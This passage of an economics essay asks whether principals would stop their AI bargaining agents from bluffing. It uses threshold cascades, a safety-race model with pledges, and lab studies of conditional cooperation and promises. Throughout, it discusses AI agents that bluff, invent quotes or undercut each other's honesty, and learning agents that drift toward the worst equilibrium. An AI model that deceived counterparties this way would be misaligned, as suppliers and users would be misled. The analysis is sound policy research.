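Restraint can also unravel in Granovetter's model. People act in the next round if their thresholds are at or below the share of people acting now. When the act is restraint, a principal's threshold is its critical belief.

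Take a market in which 10 per cent of principals always hold back, 20 per cent never do, and the other 70 per cent have critical beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share r holds back in one round, the share in the next is 0.10 + 0.70r. Suppose everyone starts out restrained:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share restrained | 100% | 80% | 66% | 56% | 49% | 45% | 33% |

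The free riders stop holding back first, which lowers the share of principals showing restraint to 80 per cent. Principals who hold back only if more than 80 per cent do so then stop too, which lowers the share to 66 per cent and leads others to stop. The decline ends at one third, made up of the 10 per cent of principals who always hold back and a third of the conditional cooperators.

By then, two thirds of the market is bluffing, but free riders make up less than a third of the bluffers. The rest would hold back if everyone else did. Contributions in laboratory groups tend to fall in a similar way.

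If a law binds only the free riders, the share practising restraint in the next round becomes 0.30 + 0.70r, and full restraint is the only resting point. Starting from one third, restraint rises to 53 per cent, then 67, then 77, and continues towards 100. If the law reaches only half of the free riders, the market settles at 67 per cent. For each free rider the law binds, about 2.3 additional conditional cooperators adopt restraint voluntarily.

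This result gives the strongest support to the claim that principals lack assurance. In practice a law would apply to everyone, since nobody can pick out the free riders in advance, but inspectors would have to worry about only a fifth of the market. The example also shows why assurance without enforcement can fail. A campaign that persuaded every principal that all the others were honest would raise restraint only to 80 per cent, because the free riders would still bluff. That level would last one round, until the others noticed the bluffing and restraint began to decline again.

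#### What the cascade depends on

The outcome depends most on the even spread of critical beliefs. If the conditional cooperators all need the same level of confidence, the market can reach a quite different outcome with the same shares of 10, 20 and 70 per cent.

| Critical beliefs of the 70% | Everyone restrained at first | No one restrained at first | No one restrained at first, law binds the free riders |
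|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| All at 2/3 | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| All at 0.85 | 10% | 10% | 30% |

If all of them need two thirds, as chains with m = 4 do, 80 per cent remain after the free riders leave, and nobody else gives up. If they need 85 per cent, they all leave at once. Binding the free riders preserves restraint in all three cases. But in the second and third it can't restore restraint in a market where bluffing is already established, because 30 per cent is too few to persuade anyone else. Such a market also needs a way for many principals to switch together.

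Smith, Heitzig and Donges (2019) refined Granovetter's model to study social tipping, in which a minority triggers collective action in a larger population. In the even-spread market, the 10 per cent who always hold back draw others in, but only up to one third. In the other two markets they draw in nobody. Whether a few scrupulous principals can change a market therefore depends on how much confidence the others need. No published study has measured this for people who use AI agents.

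The cascade also assumes that principals can see how many of the others hold back. When a practice is hidden, as with an invented quote, restraint might last for years because no one notices the free riders, or it might collapse after one widely reported scandal even if most agents are honest. Schelling made a similar point about concealed weapons, arguing that people who cannot see what others carry do not know where they are on their own payoff curve.

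Each principal in the example responds only to the last round. A principal that foresaw the whole decline would start bluffing immediately, unless it was large enough for its own restraint to keep others from abandoning theirs. Repeated dealing can give principals such a reason to hold back, but may not make cooperation much more stable. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a 2015 model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually changed, the group able to sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from all the players to none.

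### Agents that differ only slightly

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two agents care about almost the same thing but, unlike players in an assurance game, do not want to match each other's good conduct.

Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its quality q is the lower of the two numbers. Humanity wants q to be as high as possible. Each agent's payoff is q plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if both chose the same.

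If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because it loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. The other then does best by choosing 5, and the undercutting continues. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each agent 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms that optimize only their own agent's payoff would converge to the same result.

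A bonus of 4 may look large only because the scale stops at 7. If the scale ran to 700, the same bonus would be under 1 per cent of the range, and undercutting by one would still always be advantageous. Conitzer and Oesterheld likewise note that adding more levels can bring the agents' alignment arbitrarily close to perfect.

Honesty in bargaining has many levels too. A purchasing agent might say that "several" suppliers are interested when there are two, or call an old quote recent. If each chain gains by being slightly less scrupulous than its rival, a chain that is assured of its rival's honesty will only learn how honest it needs to appear. The supermarket model leaves out this problem because it gives each chain only two choices.

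A legal minimum would help here even if it didn't change what the agents want. If neither agent may go below 5, both choose 5 and get 7 each instead of 2. But neither will go above the minimum, so the people who write the rule have to set it at the level of honesty they want.

### Safety in a race

The second difficulty is that principals may prefer a market without restraint, even after taking into account what the others do. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two teams to build an AI system that will dominate a market. In each round a team either follows safety precautions, which cost money, or ignores them and works s times as fast. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and the two share it if they finish together. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability p_r.

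Han and colleagues divide the results into three regions. When p_r is below 1 − 1/s, the teams do better if both are unsafe, and both are. When it is above 1 − 1/(3s), they do better if both are safe, and both are. The teams face a dilemma between these values, because they would do better if both were safe but drift towards unsafe development.

The dilemma region turns out to contain both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. If the prize is much larger than the other gains and costs, being safe is the best response to a safe rival only when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(2s). For s = 1.5, the model then gives:

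| Risk of disaster, p_r | Better for the two teams | What prevails | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | both unsafe | unsafe | no conflict between the teams' interests |
| 33% to 67% | both safe | unsafe | prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | both safe | unsafe | assurance game, unsafe risk-dominant |
| Above 78% | both safe | safe | assurance game, safe risk-dominant |

Assurance alone could change the outcome only in the third row, which covers a fairly narrow range of risks. Across most of the dilemma region, a team certain of its rival's caution would take advantage of it.

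Han and colleagues then let the teams make a pledge before the race. It takes effect only if both agree to it, and the other team or an outside institution can slow the development of a team that breaks it. A team that refuses to pledge may work unsafely without punishment. Under one strategy in the model, a team pledges, stays safe if the other team has pledged too, and punishes cheating. It works unsafely against a team that refuses to pledge, so others can't exploit it by refusing.

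When punishment was only moderately effective, pledges reduced unsafe development in much of the dilemma region, compared with punishing unsafe teams that had promised nothing. Pledges also left teams free to take risks in the low-risk region, where general punishment made teams too cautious. Institutional enforcement gave similar results. But inefficient punishment could allow teams to pledge safety and then break their word, so pledges need a credible penalty for breaking them.

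The case for letting teams opt out is weaker than it looks, because a disaster in the model wipes out the unsafe developer's gains but harms no one else. At a 30 per cent risk of disaster, both teams may prefer an unsafe race and decline to pledge, while the people a real disaster would harm have no say.

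## Laboratory experiments on conditional cooperation

The worked cascade used invented shares for each type of principal. Economists have measured such shares in the laboratory, mostly with a game in which players choose how much to give to a common project.

### The linear public goods game

Each of four players receives 20 tokens and can keep them or put any number into the project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever gave it. A player who gives g tokens therefore earns

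20 − g + 0.4 × (total given by all four).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, losing 0.6 whatever the others do. The group gains because the four players together receive 1.6.

| | Player gives nothing | Player gives all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **The other three give nothing** | 20 | 8 |
| **The other three give all 20** | 44 | 32 |

In either row, a player earns 12 more by giving nothing, though all four would rather have 32 each than 20 each. Judged by money alone, the game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma.

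### Asking for a whole schedule

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used a version of the strategy method, in which players state in advance how they would respond to every situation that might arise. Their 44 participants were first-year students in Zurich from various fields other than economics. All of them first correctly answered ten control questions about the payoffs.

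Each student then made two decisions without knowing anyone else's. The first was an ordinary contribution between 0 and 20 tokens. The second was a table with 21 rows, one for each average amount the other three might give, and the student wrote in each row how much they would give. The roll of a four-sided die then determined which member of each group would give according to their table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. If the fourth student had written 5 in the row for 6, they gave 5 and the project received 23 tokens.

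Any row could be the one that counted, and the students played only once, so someone who cared only about their own earnings would have written 0 in all 21 rows.

Of the 44 students, 13 gave nothing, whatever the others gave. That is 30 per cent (given as a third in the abstract). Another 22, or half, gave more as the others gave more. Six gave more as the others' average rose to about 10 tokens, then less as it rose further, and the last three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others did, which Fischbacher and colleagues call "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias".

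A fixed dislike of selfishness, like m in the supermarket model, can't produce these rising schedules. Giving costs 0.6 per token whether the others give nothing or everything, so a person whose dislike of selfishness outweighs that cost should give in every row. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2020) makes the same point about altruism and warm glow. Unless the 22 students misunderstood the game, their motive must have depended on what the others did.

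### Shares in later experiments

In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found the original pattern broadly stable. Conditional cooperators were the most common type and free riders were also common, but very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others gave.

The shares differ a good deal between groups of participants. The table below adds three later studies: *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022), and *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2022). The last also reports the shares that Kocher and others found among American students in 2008.

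| Participants | Source | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 students, Zurich | Fischbacher and colleagues | 50% | 30% |
| 140 students, Zurich | Fischbacher and Gächter | 55% | 23% |
| 148 people, University of East Anglia | Fallucchi and colleagues | 53% | 22% |
| About 700 students, Nottingham | Gächter and colleagues | 53% | 22% |
| About 700 online workers, United States | Gächter and colleagues | 73% | 13% |
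| Students, United States | Kocher and others | 81% | 8% |

The American online workers were about 12 years older than the Nottingham students and played for much less money, so those two rows don't give a clean comparison of countries. But the American students behaved more like the American workers than like students in Britain or Switzerland, which suggests that nationality matters.

The cascade's 20 per cent of free riders is well within this range. Its 10 per cent of principals who always hold back looks too high, although unconditional cooperation was more common in the sequential prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that nobody holds back unconditionally, 20 per cent never hold back, and the other 80 per cent have critical beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The share holding back in each round is then 0.8 times the share in the round before, so restraint falls towards zero instead of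 settling at a third. A law that bound the free riders would still raise the share to 100 per cent.

#### Giving and not taking

A restrained agent mostly refrains from taking something, whereas players in the standard game decide how much to give. Gächter and colleagues compared the standard game with a version in which the project starts with 80 tokens and each player may withdraw up to 20. Leaving 20 tokens in the project affects everyone's earnings exactly as giving 20 does in the standard game.

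People nevertheless behaved worse when the choice was about taking. Among the American workers, the share of conditional cooperators was 67 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the giving version, and the share of free riders was 17 per cent instead of 8. The differences among the Nottingham students were 20 and 11 percentage points. (The table above combines both versions for these two groups.)

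In a separate survey, people rated leaving everything in the project as less kind than giving everything, and taking everything as less unkind than giving nothing. A principal may likewise see a rival's restraint as not especially kind and feel little need to return it. Bluffing resembles taking when suppliers still believe buyers, because it uses up existing trust. When suppliers no longer believe anyone, honesty is closer to giving.

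The types are only moderately stable. Gächter and colleagues invited some of the Nottingham students back after four months, and 119 came. In the giving version, 66 per cent were the same type as before, compared with 46 per cent expected by chance. In the taking version, the figures were 59 and 35 per cent. Still, the typical player's schedule and guess about the others together predicted their choice in an ordinary game, even five months later.

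### Why contributions fall

Contributions decline in almost every public goods experiment with repeated rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter wanted to know whether this happens because players become more pessimistic about others or because they are unwilling to match them in full. Their 140 students filled in the 21-row table and played ten rounds in groups that changed at random each round. In every round, they guessed how much the other three would give on average and earned a little extra if the guess was close.

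Contributions started at about 8 tokens on average and fell by roughly 0.6 a round. Students' guesses about what the others would give also fell, but they followed what the others gave. A student's new guess was close to a weighted average of their last guess (weight 0.57) and what the others had just given (weight 0.42). Someone who guessed 10 and then saw the others give 6 would guess about 8.3 next time.

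Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated players who formed guesses in this way but contributed exactly what they guessed others would. Contributions stayed level, so pessimism alone couldn't explain the decline. When the simulated players followed the students' real schedules instead, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory.

The students' average schedule was to give about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 of whatever the others gave. If everyone followed that rule and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, giving would drop from 8 tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settle at 1.7. The actual decline was slower because students were slow to lower their guesses about what others would give, and because they gave more during the ten rounds than their schedules implied.

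Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions would decline even without free riders. They base this partly on a simulation in which all players follow the average line, which includes the 23 per cent of students who never gave anything. Excluding those students raises the line's slope from 0.425 to about 0.55. Contributions would then settle at a little under 3 tokens, so their conclusion still holds.

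This is a more serious problem for the assurance claim than the cascade, because binding the free riders would not stop cooperation from declining. A legal minimum of conduct for every principal's agent would have to bind the conditional cooperators as well.

### Sorting and punishment

Gächter (2007) argued that conditional cooperators should be able to keep cooperation high if they know that the others in their group are also conditional cooperators. Groups of like-minded players have often done this in repeated games, where the prospect of later rounds also helps.

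Sorting works best if group members match each other's contributions closely. Four players who match exactly will stay at their starting level, but if each gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the last round, contributions will fall from 20 tokens to under 3 by the tenth round. A marketplace that admitted only conditional cooperators would therefore still have to find out how much less restraint each was prepared to show than its rivals.

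Conditional cooperators have also kept contributions high by punishing free riders. In these experiments, players see what each member gave and can pay to reduce someone else's earnings. A player who cares only about money and will not meet the others again has no reason to punish. Yet Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, found that free riders punished too. Similarly, a firm that would bluff if it could might be willing to report a competitor's bluff if it discovered one.

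### The confusion objection

People who match others' gifts may not understand that giving costs them money. In 2016, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had participants fill in the same kind of table for a game against computers. Nobody else gained from a gift, so participants had no reason to give out of fairness or kindness. According to Katuščák and Miklánek, about half the participants still behaved as conditional cooperators, much as in games between people. The conditional cooperators were also more likely than the free riders to misunderstand the game. In 2010, Ferraro and Vossler had found a similar mix of types in games against computers.

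One criticism of these studies is that participants may have wondered who, if anyone, collected the computers' earnings. Katuščák and Miklánek avoided this problem by using only human players and removing the possible motives one at a time. At first, players responded to what the other members of their group had chosen to give. The experimenters then replaced those gifts with amounts chosen by three people outside the group, so that matching could no longer return a favour. Next, a computer set the other members' gifts at random, so players had no one's example to follow but could still be bothered by unequal earnings. Finally, players saw the average of three random numbers unrelated to anyone's gift.

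Many players still gave more when this last number was higher. About two thirds of all the matching remained at this stage, which Katuščák and Miklánek attribute to causes such as confusion and the influence of any number on the screen. Dislike of unequal earnings explained about a quarter of the matching, conformity about a tenth, and reciprocity almost none.

If these estimates are right, only about a third of the matching in such experiments comes from motives that a guarantee about rivals' behaviour could affect. The result for reciprocity is more favourable to the claim, because if people were not returning favours in the first place, legally compelling their rivals to show restraint should do little to weaken their own.

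Confusion could also explain the decline in contributions, since players who wrongly believed that giving earned them more money would gradually learn that it doesn't. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) favour this explanation in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*. But Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment by Andreoni in which cooperation resumed when the game restarted, which is hard to explain if players had simply learned to keep their tokens. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also found that simple learning could not produce the usual pattern of decline.

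Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which choice would earn the most for themselves and which would earn the most for the group. This made no statistically significant difference to their schedules or to what they gave over repeated rounds. But Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, argue that no one has ruled out confusion.

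#### Matching only when it helps

Fallucchi and colleagues found a way to distinguish people who match out of habit from people who understand what matching does. Their 148 participants filled in tables for four games, one of which was the standard game. In the other three, the first few tokens were worth so little to their owner that even someone who cared only about money would gain by giving them away.

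In the simplest of these games, a player earns most by giving 7 tokens, whatever the others do. If the others give 3 each, a player who matches them without thinking makes a mistake, earning 48 pence less than by giving 7 and costing each of the others £1.60. If the others give 12 each, a player who matches them earns 75 pence less than by giving 7, but each of the others earns £2 more.

In the standard game, 27 per cent of participants were what Fallucchi and colleagues call strong conditional cooperators, who match others almost one for one. In the simplest new game, this group typically gave 7 tokens when the others gave less than that and matched them when they gave more. In another game, the most profitable gift was 9 tokens when the others gave nothing and became smaller as they gave more. Strong conditional cooperators typically gave the most profitable amount until it fell to 7, then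 matched the others, so their gifts first fell and then rose as the others gave more.

Confusion does not easily explain this, because the same people found the most profitable gift when matching would have hurt everyone, and then gave up money when matching helped the others. Across all types, only four of the 148 participants systematically made choices that hurt everyone in all three new games.

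The results are less reassuring about weak conditional cooperators, who give about half of what others give and made up 22 per cent of participants. In two of the three new games, their choices were not clearly different from those of people who maximised their own earnings. The share of people who can be relied on to knowingly match others may therefore be closer to a quarter than a half.

Participants also saw clearer screens than in earlier experiments, showing what each token would earn if they kept it or gave it to the project. Only 6 per cent of the free riders put anything into the project in their ordinary contribution, compared with 22 per cent in three earlier studies. This suggests that the older designs confused some people, but the shares of free riders and strong conditional cooperators in the tables hardly changed.

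Nobody appears to have had the same people play both the computer game and these four games. So it is still possible that a strong conditional cooperator who understands the payoffs would match a computer's choices, perhaps because following others is a habit that usually works well.

Fallucchi and colleagues think that a social norm explains their results better than inequity aversion, which would have to be extreme to produce exact matching. In their model, a player who gives s tokens less than the others' average suffers a psychological loss of ρs², where ρ measures how much the player cares about the norm. Giving more than the average brings no satisfaction. In the standard game, giving one token less saves 0.6, so anyone with ρ above 0.6 matches exactly.

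### From tokens to principals

Students in the first Zurich experiment earned about $21 on average, and participants at East Anglia earned about £23. A person might gain a similar amount by letting an agent exaggerate the condition of a used bicycle. If people treat an agent's conduct as their own, users who make small sales may be a similar mix of types to the participants in these experiments. Experiments on delegation to machines examine whether people do treat it that way.

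In the norm model, larger stakes could change the mix if the psychological cost of falling short does not grow with the money. When each token kept saves 0.6, a player with ρ = 1 matches the others exactly. When it saves 6, the player gives 3 fewer tokens than the others. When it saves 60, the player gives nothing even if the others give all 20.

None of these experiments studied firms. Several people in a firm may share the choice of an agent, and it isn't clear whose discomfort at falling below the norm would count. A firm also can't read its rivals' average restraint in a table, as the students could.

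The beneficiaries also differ, because a gift in a public goods game benefits the other players, whose conduct the giver is matching. When a supermarket's agent stops bluffing, much of the benefit goes to suppliers, but the chain is matching its rivals. A chain that follows its rivals' example will exploit suppliers as readily as it will be honest with them, depending on what the rivals do. The strong conditional cooperators at East Anglia matched others only when it made their group better off, but their choices affected no one outside the group, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would have given up money for outsiders.

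## Laboratory experiments on promises and cheap talk

The students who filled in contribution tables were told what the others in their group gave. A supermarket chain can't see how its rival's agent bargains, but the rival could announce that its agent will be honest. Economists call such an announcement cheap talk because it is free to make and binds no one. Experimenters have tested whether cheap talk reassures people in stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas.

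### Coordination without talk

In 1990 the economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published an experiment on the minimum-effort game, a stag hunt for many players. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Students at Texas A&M University chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. In each round a student earned, in dollars,

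0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

| Own effort | Lowest in group is 7 | Lowest in group is 4 | Lowest in group is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **4** | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | 0.70 |

Nobody can gain by free riding here. If everyone else chooses 7, a student who drops to 6 earns $1.20 instead of $1.30, so the only reason to choose less than 7 is doubt that the others will all choose 7.

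In groups of 14 to 16, that doubt was enough to bring effort down. Students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent had fallen to the lowest level. The experimenters then made effort free, and 84 per cent of students chose 7 immediately, rising to 96 per cent by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84 per cent fell to the lowest level within five rounds. The period of nearly universal high effort had not reassured them, though they may not have known how common it was, because the experimenters announced only the group's lowest effort.

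Small groups did much better. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that those with fixed members converged on the best outcome. This may be partly because a student with a fixed partner can choose 7 now to encourage the partner to choose it later. But group size matters even without that motive. If students consider only 7 and 1, choosing 7 is better when the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above one half. A student in a pair therefore has to be 50 per cent sure of one other person, while a student in a group of 15 whose members choose independently has to be 95 per cent sure of each of the other 14.

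A market resembles this game if one exposed bluff makes suppliers distrust every buyer. A single bluffer does less harm in the supermarket model, where the damage grows in proportion to the number of bluffers.

### Aumann's argument

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate, made before a stag hunt, may carry no information. In his example, two players earn 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the other earns 8. A player who plans to cooperate wants the other to cooperate too, since that brings 9 instead of 0. But a player who plans to defect also wants the other to cooperate, since that brings 8 instead of 7. Players will therefore promise to cooperate whether or not they plan to, so the listener learns nothing from the promise.

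The argument applies to the supermarket chains with m = 4. B's restraint raises chain A's payoff from 1 to 10 if A plans to hold back, and from 3 to 9 if A plans to bluff. Either way, A wants B to expect honesty, because that expectation would lead B to hold back. B can therefore reply that A would promise honesty whatever it planned to do. A free rider has the same reason to promise, because a bluffing chain gains g + d, or 6, from its rival's restraint whatever its own value of m.

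Skyrms's version of the stag hunt does not have this problem, because a hunter who goes for hare gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other hunter does, and so gains nothing by misleading him.

Charness reports the economist Joseph Farrell's reply that the order of decisions matters. Aumann's argument is compelling if A has already decided to bluff when it writes its message. If A is still undecided, it can reason that once B believes the promise and holds back, A will earn 10 by being honest and 9 by bluffing, so it may as well keep its word. Farrell and Matthew Rabin call a promise self-committing if the sender would want to keep it once the other player believed it. A promise of restraint is self-committing for a chain with m = 4 but not for one with m = 1, which would earn 12 by breaking it and 10 by keeping it. Charness notes that Aumann's view and Farrell's are both internally consistent,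 so theory can't settle whether B should believe a chain with m = 4.

### Tests in the stag hunt

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested messages in a stag hunt that avoids Aumann's problem. Two cooperators earned 1,000 points each, a lone cooperator earned nothing, and a defector earned 800 whatever the other did. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players cooperated 0 per cent of the time without messages, 53 per cent when one player could announce an intention, and 90 per cent when both could. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, attributes this to reassurance, since messages reduce each player's uncertainty about the other and two messages do this better than one.

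#### A small change in the payoffs

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, directly tested Aumann's argument. They recruited 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds by computer, each with a new partner. Some played the game that Cooper and colleagues had used. Others played a version in which mutual defection gave each player 700 and a lone defector got 900, so a defector now gained 200 if the partner cooperated. In the sessions with messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" before choosing.

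In both versions, over 80 per cent of the announcements promised cooperation. Mutual promises led to mutual cooperation in 137 of 148 cases in the version where defectors had nothing to gain from misleading a partner, but in only 32 of 130 cases in the version where they did. Given how people behaved in the second version, the most profitable plan was to promise cooperation and then defect.

In the second version, messages also raised the share of pairs in which one player cooperated and the other defected, from 27 per cent to 47 per cent. Messages led more people to cooperate but slightly lowered average earnings per round, from about 649 points to 638, as calculated from the frequencies that Clark and colleagues report. In the original game, by the same calculation, messages raised average earnings from 684 points to 886.

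Clark and colleagues tried a third game, in which a defector preferred the other player to defect too, so nobody had a reason to promise cooperation falsely. Only about half of the announcements promised cooperation, and most pairs ended up in mutual defection. Mutual defection paid 900 and mutual cooperation paid 1,000, and Clark and colleagues suspect that the difference was too small to make people take the risk. Principals who do tolerably well in a market full of bluffing might likewise not bother to make a pledge, even if others would believe it.

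#### Promising before or after choosing

Farrell's point about order led Charness to a different design, with 252 participants in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, one randomly chosen member of each pair wrote their intended choice on a slip of paper. Aumann's argument applied to all three stag hunts that Charness used. The critical belief was 2/3 in the least risky game, the same as for a chain with m = 4, and 7/8 in the riskiest.

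When senders wrote the message first and chose their action afterwards, 95 per cent promised to cooperate, and they kept 94 per cent of these promises. Both players cooperated in 86 per cent of pairs, compared with 16 per cent when nobody could send a message. The results hardly differed between the three games, so promises worked about as well when cooperation was riskier.

Charness then had senders record their choice before writing the message, and made sure that receivers knew this. In theory the order should not matter, because the receiver sees only the message either way. But senders now kept only 57 per cent of their promises, and both players cooperated in 38 per cent of pairs. Participants played within six groups of six. Two groups cooperated nearly all the time, two soon stopped cooperating, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. On the most cautious statistical test, these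 results did not differ significantly from those without messages.

The next table compares the experiments, including a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran as a control. For Clark and colleagues, the share of promises kept counts only cases where both players promised.

| Experiment | Promises of cooperation kept | Both cooperated, with messages | Both cooperated, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, defector has no reason to mislead | 96% | 70% | 2% |
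| Clark and colleagues, defector gains by misleading | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| Charness, stag hunts, message before choice | 94% | 86% | 16% |
| Charness, stag hunt, choice before message | 57% | 38% | 13% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 10% | 2% | not tested |

A chain with m = 4 needs to be two-thirds sure of its rival. A promise that people keep 94 or 96 per cent of the time gives it enough confidence, but one that they keep 50 or 57 per cent of the time does not.

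#### Why the results conflict

Payoffs alone can't explain why promises failed in Manchester and succeeded in Barcelona. Charness repeated the experiment with the payoffs that had led to so many broken promises in Clark and colleagues' study, but let only one player send a message. Every sender promised to cooperate, and both players cooperated in 84 per cent of pairs. He suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that handwriting may be more convincing than a computer message, or that the students in the two cities expected different things of each other. Nobody has separated these explanations.

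Results in the wider literature are also mixed. Agranov's review of experiments in *Communication in Games* finds that in stag hunts with equal payoffs, a message from one player is highly effective, while messages from both have less consistent effects. Cooper and colleagues had found the reverse. Aumann's argument therefore identifies a real weakness in promises, but people don't always behave as it describes, and experimenters can't yet predict when they will.

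The order of decisions is a particular concern for AI agents because a chain will often have chosen its agent and written the instructions before it says anything in public, and promises did worst in that order. A chain that announced its policy before buying an agent would be closer to the favourable case. But a chain can change its agent's instructions the day after the announcement, whereas a choice on a decision form is final.

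Communication can also help less when the players' gains are unequal. Agranov compared a stag hunt in which both players gained equally from the better outcome with one in which only one player gained, and communication helped much less in the second. A chain whose agent is unusually good at bluffing may have little to gain from an honest market, and exchanging promises would not change that.

### Promises in the prisoner's dilemma

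In the prisoner's dilemma that Charness used, each player earned 90 points if both cooperated and 70 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator 10. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time and kept about one promise in ten. Receivers mostly ignored these promises, cooperating after only 8 per cent of them. This suggests that the people who kept their word in the stag hunts did not do so simply out of a habit of honesty, since others from the same student population usually broke written promises when doing so earned them more.

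Yet Agranov reports broad agreement that communication raises cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and similar situations, citing reviews by David Sally (1995) and Daniel Balliet (2010) among others. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in the kind of communication allowed. Charness's senders could indicate only one of two choices, whereas people in many of the other experiments could talk freely.

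In Agranov's ranking of communication formats, face-to-face talk raises cooperation most, free written chat comes next, and messages that state only an intended choice have little or no effect. One experiment behind this ranking is a 2006 study of public goods games by Bochet, Page and Putterman, in which groups could meet in person, chat in writing or send each other only numbers. Contributions declined only slightly over the rounds in the groups that met or chatted, but exchanging numbers did little to raise cooperation. In a 2001 experiment, video conferences worked as well as meeting in person, but audio alone worked significantly worse.

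According to Agranov, these conversations seem to help people agree on what each of them should do, which makes the others' behaviour easier to predict, and to draw their attention to norms of cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, agreement alone would not lead people who cared only about money to cooperate, so conversation must also affect what some people want to do, perhaps by making it more unpleasant to let the others down. In the supermarket model, this would be a rise in m.

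#### Promises about hidden conduct

In 2006, Charness and Dufwenberg studied a case that is closer to an invented quote, because the victim can't be sure that anyone broke a promise. Player A can opt out, leaving each player with $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can either choose an action that leaves both better off on average than if A had opted out, or keep more for themselves. Even if B behaves well, chance sometimes leaves A with the same low payoff as a betrayal would, so A can't tell the two apart. If B cares only about money, B will betray A, so A should opt out.

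Letting B write freely to A made A somewhat more willing to trust B. In 2010 Charness and Dufwenberg replaced the free message with a prewritten promise from B to choose the better action, and this did not make A more trusting. Whether B had written the promise mattered more than its wording. A standard declaration that every vendor attaches to its agents might have as little effect.

### Public pledges by principals

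A company's public pledge resembles the weaker kinds of message because it is a short, prepared statement addressed to everybody. In public goods games, suggestions from a single leader raised contributions at first, but the effect soon wore off. The effect of a pledge by one prominent firm might not last long either.

Managers of rival chains could instead meet and talk, which should work better, but talking also helps cartels. Agranov reports that free conversation among sellers in market experiments led to less competition, higher prices and higher profits, whereas announcements of future prices had small and usually temporary effects. In one of these experiments, prices tended to fall in rounds when the sellers could not talk.

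A record of past conduct might persuade people more than a pledge does. Duffy and Feltovich (2002), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared messages with information about a partner's previous choice and found that players considered both. But a chain can't build a useful record if nobody can tell which of its quotes were real.

#### More principals

Group size can make a fairly reliable promise useless, mainly where a single breach spoils the outcome for everyone. Suppose all 15 players in the minimum-effort game promise to choose 7, and each independently keeps the promise 94 per cent of the time. The chance that all 14 of a player's partners keep their word is 42 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent needed to make 7 a better choice than 1. With only two players, the same promise would be more than enough. In the supermarket model, a chain with m = 4 needs only two thirds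 of its rivals to hold back, so pledges that principals keep 94 per cent of the time would be enough in a market of any size.

Experiments haven't settled how group size changes the effect of communication. Agranov's comparison across studies suggests that communication helps coordination more in pairs than in larger groups, though Agranov knows of no experiment that varied both group size and communication. Balliet's meta-analysis of social dilemmas found instead that communication had a stronger effect in larger groups.

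#### More temptation

In Charness's stag hunts, a player who broke a promise to a cooperating partner lost 10 points, while in his prisoner's dilemma they gained 30. This difference largely determined whether people kept their promises. A principal who reads a rival's pledge usually can't tell which of these situations the rival is in.

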